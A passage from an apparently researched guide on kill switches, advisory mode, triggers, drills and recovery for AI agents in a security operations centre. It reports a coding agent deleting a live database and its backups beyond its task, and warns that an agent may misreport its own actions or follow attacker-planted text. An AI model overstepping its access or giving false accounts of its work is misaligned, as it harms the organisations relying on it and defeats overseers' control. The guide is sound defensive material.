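Some of these figures need to be interpreted together. If analysts overturn fewer verdicts but still recognise the planted attacks, the agent has probably improved, whereas if they also miss more of those attacks, they are probably accepting whatever verdict the agent gives.

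## Returning an agent to advisory mode

The SOC uses its kill switch to return an agent to advisory mode when the weekly checks show that it has started closing alerts about real attacks, or when staff phone because it has locked their accounts. In advisory mode, the agent still investigates and makes recommendations, but people decide and act.

How much work the switch creates for analysts depends mostly on which authority it removes. If the agent in the running example is no longer allowed to isolate laptops, analysts have about 20 requests a day to approve, which takes about 40 minutes. If it is no longer allowed to close alerts, they have 9,800 extra recommendations a day to check. A switch that could only remove all of the agent's authority at once would create so much work that people would hesitate to use it.

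### The Entra lockouts of April 2025

An automated response can lock out legitimate users, as happened with Entra ID, Microsoft's service for managing accounts. On 18 April 2025, Microsoft found that it had been recording sign-in tokens for a small percentage of the service's users. It invalidated the tokens as a precaution, which accidentally generated alerts that the users' credentials might have leaked, according to a Microsoft statement reproduced in Office 365 IT Pros' *An Account Blocked by MACE Credential Revocation* (2025). *Microsoft Entra Lockouts Spark Concern Over New Security Feature Rollout* (Apostol, 2025) describes how administrators at multiple organisations reported widespread lockouts. Petri's *Microsoft Entra ID MACE Credential Revocation Tool Triggers Mass Account Lockouts* adds that the lockouts hit even people who signed in without a password, which suggested false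 alarms.

Nothing in these accounts suggests that a language model took part. However, a reasonable precaution set off a second automated system that treated the resulting alerts as real, and an AI agent could cause the same kind of failure. Stopping an agent therefore has to include stopping the playbooks that act on its verdicts.

The administrator who wrote about the problem for Office 365 IT Pros was among those locked out. His log shows that his account was changed at 05:01 UTC on Saturday, but Microsoft dated the alerts to Sunday in its statement, and he found no mention of the problem on its service health page. A SOC can't assume that its supplier will announce such a fault promptly, or that the people who have to fix it will still be able to sign in. The kill switch should work from an emergency account that neither the agent nor any other automated response can disable.

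### Who may use the switch, and how much it withdraws

Stopping an agent should be easier than restarting it. An analyst who sees the agent isolating the wrong machines should be able to stop it without finding a manager first. The table gives a workable division of authority for the running example.

| What the switch withdraws | Who may use it | Extra work for analysts |
|---|---|---|
| Permission to contain, for one type of action or all of them | Any analyst on duty | Up to 40 minutes a day |
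| Permission to close one alert class, such as phishing reports | Any analyst on duty | Up to 1,500 recommendations a day, about one analyst at all hours |
| Permission to close any alert | Shift lead | 9,800 recommendations a day, nearly seven analysts at all hours |
| All access, so that the agent stops investigating too | Shift lead, who then phones the SOC manager | Every alert, unaided |

The last row applies when an attacker may have manipulated or taken over the agent, since even its recommendations would then be dangerous. Every use of the switch should alert a second person by phone, because an intruder with a stolen analyst account could also use it.

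### Removing permissions in the systems the agent acts on

The simplest kill switch, a message telling the agent to stop, would fail in the cases that matter most, such as when the agent has misunderstood its task or is following text planted by an attacker.

ITPro's *Nine seconds was all it took* describes an incident at PocketOS, which makes software for car rental firms. According to its founder, Jer Crane, a coding agent was doing routine work in a test environment when it ran into a credential problem, tried to fix it, and deleted the live database and its backups with a single command. The agent later wrote that it had "violated every principle I was given". The deletion succeeded because the agent's access token allowed it. The hosting company, Railway, recovered the data and now keeps anything deleted by such a command for 48 hours.

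The switch should therefore make the identity service, the laptop management system and the firewall reject the agent's requests. This is easiest if the agent has its own account with a separate credential for each kind of authority. The SOC can then revoke the credential for isolating laptops and leave the one for reading logs. If the agent uses an analyst's account, revoking its access also locks out the analyst.

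Some systems check a credential only when they issue it, so a revoked one keeps working until it expires. Help Net Security's *Blackpoint AI SOC Agent autonomously contains identity-based attacks* (2026) reports the vendor's claim that its agent contains attacks on user accounts in under two minutes on average, and in 21 seconds at best. An agent that disabled one account every 21 seconds could disable about 170 before a new one-hour credential expired, but only 14 if the credential lasted five minutes. *SoK* (2026), a review of attacks on AI agents, recommends responding to abnormal behavior by revoking the agent's short-lived credentials, pausing its actions and preserving its session state for investigators. Restarting the agent at once could destroy the record of what went wrong.

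### What people can read in advisory mode

The 10,000 daily alerts in the running example come to about 417 an hour. In advisory mode, if an analyst needs one minute to check each of the agent's recommendations, the SOC needs about 7 analysts on duty. With the agent off, if each alert takes 20 minutes to investigate, it needs about 139. The SOC has only five on duty, which is too few for either, but the shortfall is far smaller in advisory mode.

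In advisory mode, the 200 alerts that the agent would have escalated still need a full investigation, which occupies 2.8 analysts. The other 2.2 analysts can check about 133 recommendations an hour. The agent recommends closing about 408 alerts an hour, so about 275 recommendations an hour go unchecked, or 2,200 in an eight-hour shift.

An unread alert that the agent recommends closing is no more dangerous than one it has closed itself. Returning to advisory mode therefore doesn't make the SOC miss more attacks, as long as analysts interrupt routine checks when an escalated alert arrives. The risk is that someone closes the whole backlog at the end of a shift to tidy the queue, so unread alerts should stay open with the label "not reviewed". Analysts can start with alerts that involve critical systems or for which the agent found no records, and leave the rest for the agent to process once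 it is repaired. At the time and price per alert measured for AIDA, the multi-role agent tested in ALERT-BENCH, processing 2,200 alerts would take under eight hours and cost about $240.

One minute per report is too short if the SOC has withdrawn the agent's authority because its verdicts are unreliable. Analysts in Bono's phishing trial often deferred to wrong "not malicious" verdicts, and people rushing through a backlog are unlikely to do better. At five minutes per report, with the agent's verdict hidden, the 2.2 free analysts could read about 640 of the 1,500 daily phishing reports. Reading those properly protects the organisation better than rushing through all 1,500.

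With the agent off, five analysts can investigate 15 alerts an hour, or 360 a day, which is under 4% of the total. The plan for that day has to specify which fixed playbooks take over, whom the SOC can call in, and which alerts people read first, starting with the ten or so critical ones. Under the escalation target set earlier, the agent takes a pre-approved step if nobody has decided on a critical alert after 15 minutes. An agent without credentials can't do that, so a fixed playbook with its own account has to take that step in both cases.

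### Graded autonomy in two products

Before an emergency, a SOC should find out what its product's settings do, because their names can be misleading. Microsoft Defender for Endpoint, which protects laptops and servers, lets customers choose an automation level for each group of devices. Microsoft's *Automation levels in automated investigation and remediation capabilities* lists five levels, three of which are variants of "semi". A separate feature, automatic attack disruption, contains devices and accounts during serious attacks. According to Microsoft, this feature acts without approval even when a device group is set to "semi".

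| Level | Removing malicious files | Containing devices through attack disruption | Automated investigation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | Automatic | Automatic | Runs |
| Semi (three variants) | Needs approval for all files, or only for those in certain folders | Automatic | Runs |
| No automated response | None | None | Does not run |

None of these levels puts containment in advisory mode. Choosing "semi" would not stop wrongful isolations, and choosing "no automated response" would also turn off the investigations. Defender treats approval requests as rejected after seven days, so a malicious file stays where it is if nobody responds to the request.

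Microsoft recommends full automation and reports that customers using it had 40% more high-confidence malware samples removed than customers using lower levels of automation. Customers chose their own settings and may have differed in other ways, so the figure does not measure the effect of automation alone.

Darktrace, which sells software for detecting and containing attacks, offers a setting much closer to advisory mode. In this setting, called Human Confirmation, the software recommends an action and waits for approval. Darktrace's *Autonomous Response* says customers can also restrict autonomous action to certain times, devices or events, and that many move from Human Confirmation to full autonomy "within weeks". In one attack described on Darktrace's blog, the software recommended blocking a suspicious download, nobody confirmed the block, and the affected machine went on to contact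 the attacker's server. Darktrace argues that autonomous mode would have stopped the download at once. That is plausible, but Darktrace sells autonomous response and has little reason to publish cases in which waiting prevented an outage.

### Automatic triggers

People may take too long to notice that an agent has gone wrong, especially at night. PYMNTS's *CrowdStrike Lets Security Teams Kill Rogue AI Agents* cites a Cloud Security Alliance survey of 418 IT and security professionals about AI agents in general. Asked what happens when an agent oversteps its job, only 11% said they automatically block it, while 38% said they wait for a person's approval and 24% said they only log the event.

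The thresholds below are examples for the running example. Software outside the agent should do the counting.

| Trigger | Example threshold | Authority withdrawn |
|---|---|---|
| Burst of containments | A sixth laptop isolation requested within an hour, when 20 a day is normal | All containment |
| Rise in reversals | Analysts reverse 6 of the last 20 account lockouts, when 2 is normal | Account lockouts |
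| Failed test alert | The agent closes a planted attack that it escalated in every earlier run | Closing alerts in that class |
| Lost log source | Ten minutes without records from a source that normally sends some every minute | Closing alerts in every class that depends on it |

A threshold for returning an agent to advisory mode has to allow for isolations that cluster by chance. If 20 isolations a day occur independently and are equally likely at any hour, a threshold of six in a clock hour would cause about two false triggers a year, and a threshold of five would cause about 15. If all 20 isolations fall within 12 working hours, a threshold of six would cause about 32. A SOC should therefore test a threshold on several months of its own records before using it.

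The reversal trigger suits actions that are usually right. If 10% of lockouts are normally reversed, a batch of 20 will reach the trigger's threshold of 6 reversals by chance about 1% of the time. If the reversal rate rises to 40%, 87% of batches will reach it. The trigger can't work for the laptop isolations because 19 of the 20 each day are already wrongful, a rate the SOC accepts.

#### The cost of a false trigger

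Suppose the burst trigger fires by mistake and analysts need an hour to find that nothing is wrong. With one attack a day, there is a 1 in 24 chance that an attack arrives in that hour. If a person takes 30 minutes to respond and the attack does $20,000 of damage, the expected loss is about $830, plus $75 for an hour of an analyst's time. Without a trigger, an agent that wrongly isolated a laptop every 21 seconds for an hour would cost about $34,000, at $200 per laptop. Stopping it after five isolations limits the loss to $1,000. On these invented figures, one correct trigger saves more than 30 times what a false one costs, so the SOC can use a fairly sensitive setting for containment.

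The calculation is too favourable because isolations also come in bursts during a real outbreak, when the SOC most needs fast containment. The trigger should therefore phone the analyst on duty, as a critical alert does, and let them approve all the waiting isolations together or raise the limit for an hour.

#### Triggers that an attacker provokes

An attacker who knows the thresholds could try to force the agent into advisory mode before the real attack. Elastic's *Microsoft Entra ID Excessive Account Lockouts Detected* is a published rule for detecting attackers who guess so many passwords that Entra ID locks the accounts. If the burst trigger counted those lockouts, an outsider could set it off without entering the network, so the trigger should count only the agent's own actions.

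An intruder could still put known malware on six laptops so that the agent tries to isolate them all. This would do the attacker little good, because it alerts an analyst and reveals the intrusion. It would be worthwhile only if a trigger disabled too many protections. For example, if a burst of laptop isolations also switched off the fixed controls that lock confirmed stolen accounts, infecting six laptops would leave those accounts unprotected.

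If an attacker cuts off a log source, the agent loses its authority to close alerts that depend on that source. This is acceptable because the agent might otherwise have taken the missing records as a sign that nothing was wrong.

### Stopping the agent and listing what it did

Once the switch has blocked new actions, some earlier ones will still be under way. A laptop that was off when the agent ordered its isolation may disconnect from the network when someone turns it on the next morning. The SOC should cancel orders that have not yet taken effect and let a person decide what to do with those that are half finished. If the agent has changed a program's password in one system but not in another, finishing the change may do less harm than abandoning it.

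Security Boulevard's *Agentic AI in the SOC* recommends that quarantines and blocks expire automatically unless someone extends them, which limits the harm from a mistake. But after the SOC stops an agent, a timer could reconnect a compromised machine while everyone is busy with the agent. The SOC should freeze the timers until someone has checked each case.

The next task is to list all of the agent's recent actions. The list should start from when the agent was last known to work properly, such as its last passed test, not from when somebody first noticed a problem. TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an opinion article by a co-founder of the security company Mitiga, advises treating an agent's account of its own actions as a claim and relying on the logs of the systems that received its commands. This is sound advice, because an agent that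 isolated the wrong server may have recorded that it isolated the right one.

Many organisations probably can't produce such a list quickly. IT Brew's *How to catch and kill a rogue agent* cites a survey by the software vendor WanAware in which about 90% of IT leaders were confident they could find a rogue agent, but only 26% expected to gauge the damage within minutes.

### Undoing wrongful actions

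Reversing all of the agent's actions at once is dangerous. If the agent isolated 20 laptops that day and an attacker controls one of them, reversing all 20 lets the attacker back in. Administrators faced the same problem in the Entra lockouts. They could unblock users by marking them as safe, but Petri reports that they were advised to do so only if the time of the risk rating matched the incident, since other accounts might have been at real risk.

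A person should check each of the agent's actions before reversing it, starting with those that disrupt the most people. *SENTINEL-RL* attaches the reversal script to the incident ticket so that an analyst can run it with one click. The script must run under the analyst's credentials or those of a separate recovery account, because a script that depends on the agent's credentials stops working once someone uses the kill switch.

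Some systems undo their own failed changes. *Autonomous Incident Resolution at Hyperscale* (2026) describes an agent for running large networks that saves a device's configuration before changing it and restores it automatically if later checks fail. This suits network repairs, where a device that stops responding is a sign of failure. But an isolated laptop is supposed to stop responding, so the same check could undo every correct isolation. Other automation can also undo containment. Microsoft warns that a routine job that keeps all current employees' accounts enabled may reactivate an account that attack disruption has disabled.

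People also disagree about what makes a good repair. Li, CH-Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Human-Guided Harm Recovery for Computer Use Agents*, collected 1,130 comparisons of plans for repairing harm done by AI agents. Raters tended to prefer fast, narrowly targeted repairs to thorough ones, but two people rating the same pair agreed only slightly more often than chance. The raters were not responding to a real intrusion, in which a fast repair may leave the attacker in place. Even so, the disagreement is a good reason for a SOC to decide its order of repair in advance.

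#### What a reversal leaves behind

| Action | What people can restore | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Ending a user's sessions | The user signs in again | Unsaved work is lost, and automated jobs may fail until someone signs them in |
| Destroying a password or key | Staff issue a new one | Every program that used the old one fails until someone updates it |
| Deleting a file or database | Staff restore a backup, if the agent could not delete that too | Changes since the backup are lost |
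| Restarting or cleaning a machine | The machine works again | The evidence in memory or in overwritten files is gone |
| Sending a warning to a customer | Staff send a correction | The customer has already read it and may have acted |
| Closing an alert about a real attack | An analyst reopens it | The attacker has had the time in between |

*SENTINEL-RL* classifies ending a session as reversible, which is roughly true for most office staff. But ending the session of a program that transfers payments overnight may cause a missed deadline. Security Boulevard describes a similar mistake in a hypothetical case where an agent disables what looks like an administrator's account and cuts off a system that brings in revenue.

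### Reopening closures and restoring authority

Reviewing the agent's closures is a much larger job. In the running example, a faulty version that ran for three days would have closed 29,400 alerts, which would take 2,450 hours to review at five minutes each. The SOC can narrow the review to the affected alert classes and to closures without supporting records. It can also have the previous version investigate the same alerts, so that analysts investigate only those on which the two versions disagree. If the versions disagreed on 2% of the 4,500 phishing reports closed in those three days, analysts would have 90 to investigate, which would take about 30 hours.

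Some of those alerts may turn out to be real attacks that are now several days old. Analysts should treat them as critical and look for what the attacker has done since, because locking the account from the first alert may no longer be enough.

People who lost access need a short message through a channel they can still use. It should explain what happened, whether their account or machine was ever in danger, and whom to call if something is still broken. Owners of affected systems need a list of the actions and when they happened so they can look for failed jobs and missing transactions. If customers or personal data were involved, the organisation's lawyers have to decide whether anyone else must be told.

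The SOC should restore authority only when somebody has found the cause of the failure, added the failed cases to the agent's tests, and run the repaired version through the same shadow trial as any new one. Two named people should both have to approve the decision. The SOC can restore authority for one alert class or action at a time, with a lower hourly limit for the first weeks. A growing backlog does not justify skipping these conditions, although it will be the most common argument for doing so. If the previous version was sound, the SOC can return to it while the repair continues.

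### The stop requirement in the EU AI Act

In the European Commission's current text of the EU AI Act, *Article 14* requires providers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can disregard, override or reverse the output. Those people must also be able to interrupt the system with a "stop" button or a similar procedure that brings it to a halt "in a safe state".

Most SOC agents probably fall outside this duty. If one did count as high-risk, it would most likely be as a safety component of critical infrastructure, such as electricity or water supply. The Act's introductory text, as reproduced by Mishcon de Reya, excludes components intended solely for cybersecurity. McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* reports that the Commission's 2026 draft guidelines do the same, and list cybersecurity monitoring of energy grid networks as an example that is not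 high-risk. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act, also narrows "safety component" to systems intended to protect people's health and safety or property.

The exclusion has limits. Under the draft guidelines, an AI system is high-risk if it detects anomalies in grid data to monitor power distribution or shutdown procedures. A security agent that also did this would no longer serve cybersecurity alone. An agent that assessed employees' conduct could fall under the separate rules for AI in employment. The guidelines are not binding, as Addleshaw Goddard notes, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can settle what the Act means.

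The amendment moved the start of the duties for high-risk systems from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for standalone systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into regulated products. According to McCann FitzGerald, standalone systems already in use before the 2027 date are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those used by public authorities have until August 2030 to comply.

The phrase "safe state" is useful to a SOC even where the law doesn't apply. A machine tool is usually in a safe state when it stops moving. If a SOC agent stops completely, 417 alerts an hour go uninvestigated, so switching it to advisory mode is normally safer.

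### A drill and its pass marks

Security Boulevard suggests a tabletop exercise, in which a team talks through what it would do if the agent were wrong. This tests the plan, but not whether the firewall still accepts the agent's credentials. *SoK* recommends running regular drills and recording how long containment takes.

The SOC in the running example could hold this drill every three months, at an unannounced hour and at least once a year at night. A tester loads six spare laptops, one after another, with a harmless file that security products are designed to report as malware. One of the first five also carries a simulated attack. The agent isolates the first five laptops, and its request to isolate the sixth sets off the burst trigger. An analyst then uses the kill switch to withdraw the agent's remaining authority and works through the sequence.

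| What the SOC checks | Pass mark |
|---|---|
| Time from the use of the switch to the agent's last action in any system | One minute |
| Harmless test commands sent with the agent's credentials to every connected system | All refused |
| The agent's investigations and recommendations | Continue to reach analysts |
| List of the agent's actions in the past 24 hours | Ready in 15 minutes, with nothing missing when compared with the target systems' logs |
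| The four wrongly isolated laptops | All reconnected within 30 minutes |
| The laptop with the simulated attack | Still isolated at the end |
| Real critical alerts that arrive during the drill | A human decision on each within 15 minutes |
| Alerts that nobody has read | All open and marked "not reviewed" |
| Attempt by one person to restore the agent's authority | Refused |

Once a year, the SOC should also switch the agent off completely for an hour during the day. About 417 alerts will arrive and the five analysts will investigate perhaps 15, so they pass if those 15 include every critical alert. The agent can work through the rest afterwards.

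If any system accepts a command after the stop, the agent should lose its authority in that system until the SOC has repaired the switch and passed the drill again.
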